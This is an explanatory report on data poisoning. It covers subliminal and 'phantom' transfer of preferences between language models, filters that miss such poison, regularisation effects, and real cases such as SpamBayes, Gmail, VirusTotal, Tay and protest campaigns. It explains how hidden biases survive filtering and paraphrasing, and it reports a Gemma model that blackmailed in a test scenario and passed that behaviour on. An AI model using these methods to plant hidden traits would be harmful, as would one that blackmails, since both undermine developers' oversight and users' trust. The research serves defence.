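| Different starting parameters, same data order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different architecture (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 points |

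All these effects were statistically significant, but the strongest transfer between different Pythia models often came after long training that also made the students worse at ordinary language. Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, saw the same pattern in larger models. After training on a million number sequences from a Qwen model with a preference for cats, a Qwen student named the cat as its favourite animal in 57% to 80% of answers. A Llama student named the cat in a few percent of answers, up from none of 1,000 before training.

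Part of the signal can simply be how often each number appears. When Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's sequences with numbers drawn at random in the same proportions, 40% to 92% of the same-model transfer remained in Pythia, but only 5% to 36% remained in OLMo. In earlier tests on larger chat models, shuffling the numbers removed most of the effect. The features of the data that carry the preference therefore seem to vary from model to model.

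### Poison that crosses model families

In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) replaced the number lists with ordinary instructions, such as requests to explain a term or tell a story. They told the teacher to be concise and to feel positively about a chosen subject: Catholicism, Ronald Reagan, Stalin or the United Kingdom. They then removed every answer that matched any of about 100 patterns for the subject, or in which another language model detected any favourable sentiment. The remaining answers looked like a dataset for teaching brevity.

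Students from several model families still acquired the preference, which the experimenters measured with 50 questions of the form "Name your favourite …". Data from a Gemma-3 teacher worked on OpenAI's GPT-4.1, OLMo and Gemma-3 itself. Similarity to the teacher poorly predicted the strength of the effect. In a further test with Gemma-3 data, the Reagan poison succeeded in 96% of answers from Qwen3-14B but only 6% from Gemma-4-12B, while the Catholicism poison succeeded in 12% from Qwen and 38% from Gemma.

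The attack also worked after another model had paraphrased every answer. GPT-4.1 still named Reagan 60% of the time and Catholicism 44%, compared with 80% and 64% when the defender only removed a random tenth of the data. The poison for Stalin lost more of its effect, and its rate fell from 33% to 8%.

The poison transferred better through open-ended prompts than factual ones, as expected if the teacher needs some freedom to express a preference. Success depended on the share of poisoned answers rather than the number, so 2,000 poisoned answers with 3,000 clean ones worked about as well as 4,000 with 6,000. This differs from Souly and colleagues' backdoors, probably because clean answers counteract a general preference but not a response to a rare trigger.

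### What the filters missed

Leftover references to the subject do not seem to explain the attack, which still worked after the removal of everything that an informed judge could link to the subject. In a companion post, *Phantom transfer and the basic science of data poisoning*, the same team acknowledged that the datasets contained some of these references. The Stalin data, for example, repeatedly mentioned "forging ahead" and crushing dissent. The team said they could not identify the poison.

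Feng and colleagues later listed words that suggest Catholicism without naming it, such as "grace" and "reverence", and found one of them in about one answer in 200. A newer judge model rejected about half of those answers and only 2% of the others. When the experimenters generated new data and filtered it with this judge, students named Catholicism about half as often, though this was a single run.

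The remaining signal may be spread too thinly across the dataset to detect by judging answers one at a time. In *Towards Identifying the Dataset Biases Causing Phantom Transfer*, Jürß and Liò (2026) converted each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning, subtracted the numbers for a clean model's answer to the same prompt, and averaged the differences over the whole dataset. They then found the 20 terms in a large vocabulary closest to that average. With a clean copy of the teacher for comparison, a term related to the true subject appeared among them 97% of the time, and terms related to one of the other subjects 7% of the time. Without that copy, the figures were 57% and 11%.

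Averaging explains how this can work when filters fail. Suppose a preference shifts each answer by a fiftieth of the standard deviation between answers. Nobody could see that in one answer, but over 50,000 independent answers the average shift is about 4.5 times its standard error. Training also adds up small effects from many examples, so a model can learn the same shift.

The traces differed between teacher models. For the United Kingdom, GPT-4.1's data lay close to words such as "telly" and "bloke", while Gemma's data lay close to "Antiques" and "Pub". Most language models will have learned to associate all of these words with Britain, which could explain why the poison works across model families.

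Traits can also pass between models by accident. Conmy (2026), in *Open distillation of hereditary traits*, trained a small Llama model on a Qwen model's answers to 20,000 general prompts, after removing the few about sensitive Chinese topics. The student then denied about 35% of documented facts about these topics, compared with 1% before training and about 44% for the teacher. Blackmail transferred less consistently. A Gemma model that blackmailed in nearly every run of a test scenario passed almost none of this behaviour to a Qwen model, but raised the rate in a Nemotron model from about 5% to 26%.

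### Does one account cover both?

One broad account covers both number lists and ordinary text. Let u be a direction in the victim's parameters that strengthens the trait. Poison works if the training steps it causes have, on average, a positive inner product with u. When the poison consists of number lists, the models' shared starting parameters make this likely. When it consists of ordinary text, shared associations between words and subjects could have the same effect, even in models that have no parameters in common.

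Tang and colleagues found some evidence for two such routes. In one experiment, the students learned from the teacher's probabilities for each next word, so that they could see the teacher's slight preference for "bear" even in text that never mentioned animals. When the experimenters excluded animal names from the loss, some transfer remained between copies of the same model. From one Pythia model to a larger one, almost none did. The part that crossed between models therefore depended mostly on words with an obvious meaning. (Some related words may have stayed in the loss, so the part that remained wasn't necessarily free of meaning.)

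The more specific accounts don't yet fit both cases. The argument from a shared starting point can't explain transfer from Gemma to GPT-4.1. The steering-vector account is hard to reconcile with a test in which Draganov and colleagues generated data by steering a model toward a subject instead of instructing it. They didn't filter the answers, and many praised the subject openly, yet in most settings fewer than 20% of the students' answers named it or something similar. If word associations alone explained transfer, open praise should work better than faint traces. Draganov and colleagues call the result confusing, and the features that cause phantom transfer remain unidentified.

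### The victim's training settings

Even with the right model and data, the poison may fail because of how the victim trains. Feng and colleagues trained Qwen students on 25,800 number sequences from a copy of the same model that favored cats. A student with all its parameters trained named the cat 3% of the time, compared with 87% for a student that trained only a very small "low-rank adapter", which restricts the change in each weight matrix to a single direction.

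Other forms of regularisation had similar effects. With 10,000 sequences, a student with a large adapter showed no preference for cats, but penalising the size of the adapter's weights raised the rate of preferring cats to 78%. With phantom-transfer data about Catholicism, the rate was 53% for a small adapter and 14% for full training. Using more distinct examples also increased transfer, and with 500,000 sequences even full training passed on the preference for cats strongly.

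Regularisation protected the victim models in Demontis and colleagues' experiments because the poison consisted of unusual points, and a regularised model changes less in response to each one. Here, by contrast, every example pushes the student slightly in the same direction. A student with many free parameters can memorise the sequences one by one, while a restricted student has to find a simple change that fits them all, and the teacher's preference is apparently such a change. Strong regularisation can therefore protect against one kind of poison and increase the effect of another.

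### Victims that keep learning

An attacker targeting an online learner also doesn't know the victim's learning rate or its state when the poison arrives. In the earlier toy stream, suppose the attacker's surrogate uses a learning rate of η = 0.1 but the victim uses 0.05. A poison point at the end of the stream then moves the victim by 0.8 instead of the expected 1.6. A poison point at the start, followed by nine honest examples, leaves a final deviation of about 0.11 instead of the expected 0.02. The attacker therefore overestimates the effect of late poison and underestimates the effect of early poison, and may corrupt the wrong part of the stream.

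Direct tests are rare. *Transfer-based Adversarial Poisoning Attacks for Online (MIMO-)Deep Receivers* (2024) tests neural-network radio receivers that keep retraining as the signal path changes. They learn from pilots, which are known symbols sent by the transmitter. The attacker doesn't know the victim's model, so it computes disturbances on a surrogate model and adds them to the pilots over the air. In simulations, this significantly worsened reception when the signal path was changing quickly. Such a receiver can't stop updating, because it would soon be out of date.

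Shumailov and colleagues' reordering attack also used a surrogate to attack a model during training, but it is only partly a second case because the victim trained on a fixed dataset over many passes.

Tang and colleagues' experiments are relevant to victims that change during training, although they weren't designed as attacks on a stream. They saved a model at 13 points in its original training, made a biased teacher from each version, and trained every version on every teacher's numbers. The strength of transfer was roughly the product of a teacher factor and a student factor, adjusted for how close the two versions were in training. Poison from an older version was not always weaker. For example, numbers from the teacher made at step 85,000 affected later versions more than they affected the step-85,000 version itself.

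An attacker with an old copy of a model may still be able to poison its successor. But a model's ability to influence other models and its susceptibility to their influence don't always develop together. In a related experiment with next-word probabilities, teachers from late in training passed almost nothing to a student from step 2,000, while teachers from step 2,000 did influence late students. So poison that fails on the current version of a model may work on a later one.

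## Have deployed learning systems been poisoned?

Attackers have tried to poison learning systems that millions of people use, but there is little public evidence that they changed what a model had learned. Outsiders usually see only a system's answers. If a chatbot repeats a lie, it may have learned the lie in training, through changes to its parameters, or it may have found the lie on a web page it looked up to answer the question. Deleting the page would stop the chatbot from repeating the lie only in the second case.

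The evidence comes from experiments on real software, operators' accounts of attacks on their own systems, and public campaigns whose effects nobody has measured.

### An experiment on a real spam filter

In 2008, Nelson, Barreno and colleagues attacked SpamBayes, a spam filter with more than 700,000 downloads at the time, in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*. They assumed that an organisation retrains the filter regularly, perhaps weekly, on all the mail it receives. Their attacker can write the body of an email but not its headers, and every attack email is correctly labelled as spam in the training data.

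SpamBayes scores each word from 0 (typical of legitimate mail) to 1 (typical of spam). Leaving aside a correction for rare words, the score is

a/(a + b),

where a is the share of spam emails that contain the word and b is the share of legitimate emails that do. Suppose a word appears in 20 of 5,000 legitimate emails and one of 5,000 spam emails. Its score is about 0.05. If the attacker sends 101 emails that contain the word, it now appears in 102 of 5,101 spam emails, and its score rises to 0.83.

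An attacker who knows nothing about the victim's mail can put a whole dictionary into each email. When Nelson and colleagues added 101 such emails, each containing 90,000 common words from online discussion groups, to a training set of 10,000, the spam filter misclassified 36% of legitimate mail. The attack emails made up only 1% of the messages but most of the text. In a test with 204 attack emails, they contained 6.4 times as many words as all the original mail, so limiting the length of training emails would probably have weakened the attack.

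They also tried to block one particular email, such as a competitor's bid for a contract. With 300 attack emails and a training set of 5,000, an attacker who guessed 30% of the email's words changed how the filter classified it in 60% of cases.

One defence tested each email before the filter learned from it, by training small filters with and without the email and comparing their errors. This caught every dictionary email without rejecting any of 120 ordinary spam emails. It missed attacks aimed at a single email, because they caused few extra errors on the mail used for testing. In *interesting paper*, a post to the SpamBayes mailing list, Van Gasse (2008) wrote that he already did something similar by intuition when he trained his filter by hand.

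The experiment changed the learned scores that serve as parameters in SpamBayes, a real spam filter. But it used archived mail, so nobody's working inbox was at risk. Some other filters, such as SpamAssassin, use a learned score as only one of several tests.

### What outsiders could have changed in web data

Most research on poisoning assumes that attackers can get their data into the training set. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues tested this assumption in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023). Many large image datasets are only lists of captions and web addresses, and each user downloads the pictures from those addresses. Some of the domains have expired, and whoever buys one controls what later users download from it. For $60 a year, an outsider could have controlled at least 0.01% of a dataset of about 400 million images, or more than 40,000 pictures.

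Carlini and colleagues bought a few of these domains, served no images from them, and counted more than 800 dataset downloads that they could have poisoned. They also replaced 1,000 images (0.00025% of the total) in a private copy of the data and trained a model on it. The attack changed the model's answer for a chosen image 60% of the time.

Attackers have less time to poison text from Wikipedia. Editors often reverse vandalism within minutes, but developers train on periodic snapshots of the site, and a false edit present when a snapshot is taken stays in it. Carlini and colleagues estimated from past editing records that an attacker could have put malicious edits into 6.5% of the articles in an English snapshot. They made no edits themselves, and the estimate would be lower if it included the effects of account bans and limits on the rate of editing.

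"Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets Is Practical" also reports a search for signs that someone had already exploited expired domains. In a dataset of 3.3 million images, one domain fitted the pattern of an attack, but its new owner was a speculator who used it to show advertisements. The search found nothing malicious in a sample of domains from a dataset of 400 million images. It covered only one method of attack on two datasets, so it does not show whether attackers have used other methods.

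Six of the datasets now come with digital fingerprints that reveal any change to an image. Checking the fingerprints protects users from the attack, but it also rejects images with harmless changes such as resizing. Of 2.9 million images from one dataset that were still online, only 1.1 million matched the originals.

### Gmail's "not spam" button

Operators see real attacks but seldom publish measurements of their models. In *Attacks against machine learning* (Bursztein, 2018), a Google researcher reported that some of the most advanced spammer groups regularly marked huge numbers of spam emails as "not spam" to mislead Gmail's filter. He counted at least four large attempts between late November 2017 and early 2018.

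Unlike the attacker in the SpamBayes experiment, these spammers could attach false labels. Nelson and colleagues had warned that training a filter on attack emails labelled as legitimate could enable stronger attacks, which would get spam into inboxes.

The spammers were trying to change the classifier's parameters, since Google could use the reports as training data. Bursztein did not report whether they succeeded. Google may have discarded most of the false reports before training. Gmail also combined several classifiers with a system that tracks senders' reputations, so false reports could have shifted one classifier without letting much more spam through. Bursztein recommends limiting how many examples each user can contribute, comparing each new classifier with the old one on the same traffic, and releasing it only if it passes a fixed test.

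Other abuse of feedback need not involve learning. Bursztein also describes users of the forum 4chan who left thousands of one-star ratings for CNN's app in 2017 to lower its ranking. If an app store calculates rankings directly from ratings, such a campaign changes the inputs to a formula, and deleting those ratings undoes its effect.

### Altered files on VirusTotal

VirusTotal is a website where anyone can upload a file and see which antivirus programs flag it. Antivirus companies also collect the uploaded files to improve their products. *Immunity from antimalware automation attacks* (Batchelder and Jia, 2013) described how someone used this file sharing to probe the systems of Microsoft and other companies.

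In March and April 2013, an unknown party uploaded about 300 clean files with inserted fragments of malware signatures, the patterns that antivirus software uses to recognise malicious files. Many companies' systems created signatures for the files and passed them on. Microsoft's automatic system produced a signature that also matched clean code, which caused a false alarm, and a partner that copied a signature had a false alarm too. About 2,000 junk files followed from late April, apparently to test for weaknesses in the signatures. Microsoft responded by detecting altered clean files automatically and making one type of signature stricter.

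Here, outsiders' data did change what a deployed system had stored, but it changed a list of patterns, not the parameters of a statistical model. The case resembles in this way the attacks on worm detectors that researchers demonstrated in 2006. The outsiders' purpose is also uncertain. Batchelder and Jia searched three months of records for a deliberate attempt to cause harm and found six suspicious events but "nothing conclusive".

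A later case is weaker evidence, although catalogues of attacks on AI list it as poisoning. According to AVID (2023), a database of AI vulnerabilities, McAfee researchers noticed an unusual rise in reports of one family of ransomware, malware that locks a victim's files for payment. PromptRiskDB, another catalogue, dates the incident to 2020. Someone had used a code-rewriting program to produce many variants of one file and uploaded them within a short time. The variants shared between 74% and 98% of their code and had the same compilation time.

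Many of the variants would not run, but antivirus companies still classified them as ransomware. An early version of the catalogue entry, *added VirusTotal case-study*, claims that the variants poisoned the data from which models learn to identify this family. Neither that entry nor AVID's reports measurements of any model. "Ransomware" is arguably a reasonable label for a broken copy of ransomware, and the uploader may only have been testing the rewriting program.

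Laboratory work suggests this route could affect a learned model. Lan, Demetrio and colleagues inserted small malicious patterns into harmless software so that antivirus programs would flag it, then used the resulting false labels to poison malware classifiers.

### Tay

People outside computer security are most likely to know the case of Microsoft's chatbot Tay. Microsoft released it on Twitter in March 2016, and its website carried the line "the more you chat with Tay the smarter she gets", as quoted in IBTimes UK's *Microsoft apologises for teen AI Tay's behaviour*. Users soon got it to post abuse. Microsoft suspended the account within 16 hours, after more than 96,000 tweets, according to Wikipedia's *Tay (chatbot)*.

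Peter Lee, who apologised on Microsoft's behalf, blamed a coordinated attack by some users who exploited a vulnerability in Tay. He did not explain how the attack worked. PCWorld reported a popular theory that users told Tay to "repeat after me", and that Tay both repeated their words and added them to its vocabulary.

Tay's offensive tweets alone do not show that its parameters changed, because a program can repeat a sentence without learning anything. Its conversation logs could show whether phrases from one user later appeared in replies to people who had not prompted them. The public tweets are weaker evidence because some observers suspected Microsoft of editing them, and replies on one controversial subject were so similar that they seemed pre-written. Tay clearly failed under hostile input, but it is unknown whether anyone poisoned it.

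### Campaigns against AI companies

Some people now openly try to poison AI models as a protest. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* (August 2026) describes a growing movement whose members hope to make future models less useful by feeding them bad data.

Poison Fountain, a project launched in January 2026, asks website owners to hide links to poisoned data in their pages, where the programs that collect training data will find them. The project says on its website that it wants to "inflict damage on machine intelligence systems". Landymore (2026), in *Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems*, reports that an anonymous source in the project told *The Register* that its members work for major US AI companies. The source said the poison is computer code with logic errors and other bugs. Landymore notes that it is unclear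 how many sites will take part and whether AI companies can easily filter the data out.

Earlier experiments give reason to doubt the campaign will do much harm. Anand (2026) warns in *The hidden cost of data poisoning in machine learning* that fewer than 300 poisoned files can mislead a language model, which fits the 250 documents that Souly and colleagues needed for a backdoor. But faulty code, unlike a backdoor, is not tied to a rare trigger, so its effect should depend on its share of the training data. Poison Fountain would have to get ten billion tokens past the developers' filters to supply 0.1% of a ten-trillion-token training set.

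Artists have the narrower aim of protecting their own work. Landymore mentions software that subtly changes their images to disrupt models trained on those images. Nightshade, the best-known example, is designed to make image generators learn false links between words and pictures. It works only if the changes transfer to the victim model. Outsiders cannot easily measure its effect, because they would need to know how many altered images a company had used and compare its model with one trained without them.

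### False stories that chatbots repeat

Campaigners have had more visible success with AI search tools. A Reddit group devoted to poisoning, founded in January 2026, had 46,000 followers by August, according to AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026). After people posted false reports that Donald Trump had died of rabies on 7 June 2026, DuckDuckGo's AI summary stated this as fact when users asked whether he was dead. Reddit told AdNews that it had not acted against the group because the group's content was clearly satire.

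By 19 August, DuckDuckGo appeared to have corrected the answer. The error probably came from web pages the system retrieved to answer the question, since a claim learned in training would usually take longer to appear and be harder to remove.

In a clearer demonstration, a technology journalist spent 20 minutes writing a web page that ranked him first among technology reporters at eating hot dogs. Within 24 hours, Google's Gemini app was repeating the claim. Schneier quotes the journalist's account under the heading *Poisoning AI Training Data*, but the speed suggests that the claim reached Gemini through live search rather than training.

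In *AI poisoning*, Wilkowski (2026) gives another example from Google's AI summaries, which described a cat that wore a top hat and spoke Cantonese. He accepts that people can often manipulate AI systems but doubts that this amounts to resistance to companies that exploit creative work.

Propaganda written for chatbots to repeat raises the same problem of evidence. A chatbot with web access that repeats a false story may have learned it in training or found it through web search. To tell which, a tester would have to switch off web search and compare models trained before and after the story appeared. Robbie Ford, a media researcher at Monash University, told AdNews that the poisoning groups were doing much the same as brands that try to influence AI answers.

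### Real attackers and laboratory attackers

Wang and Chaudhuri's laboratory attacker knows the victim's parameters and every future example. Real attackers have had to work from much less:

| Case | What the attackers could see | What they could change | Known effect on the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpamBayes experiment | The filter's public code, and sometimes part of an expected email | The text of emails that the filter learned as spam | Learned word scores changed |
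| Gmail, 2017–18 | Whether their own test emails reached an inbox | "Not spam" reports from accounts they controlled | Not disclosed |
| VirusTotal, 2013 | Which antivirus programs flagged a file | The files they uploaded | Automatic signatures changed |
| VirusTotal, 2020 | Which antivirus programs flagged a file | The files they uploaded | Companies flagged the files; nobody measured a model |
| Tay, 2016 | Tay's replies | Messages to Tay | Offensive replies; no proof of learning |
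| Poison Fountain | Little about how companies filter data | Data linked from participating websites | Unknown |
| DuckDuckGo, 2026 | The AI summary | Posts on Reddit | Probably only the pages it consulted |

None of the public accounts describes an attacker who calculated gradients or trained a surrogate model. The attackers relied on large volumes of data, guesswork and repeated attempts. Repetition can partly make up for not being able to see inside the system. In most experiments, the attacker has a fixed budget and one training run. A spammer, however, can send a test email after each attempt, see whether it gets through, and try something else the following week.

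Laboratory studies also tend to leave out the safeguards around a deployed model, such as limits on each user's influence, additional classifiers and staff who can reverse an update. The SpamBayes experiment comes closest to what an ordinary attacker could do, because the attack required only a list of words and the victim's email address.
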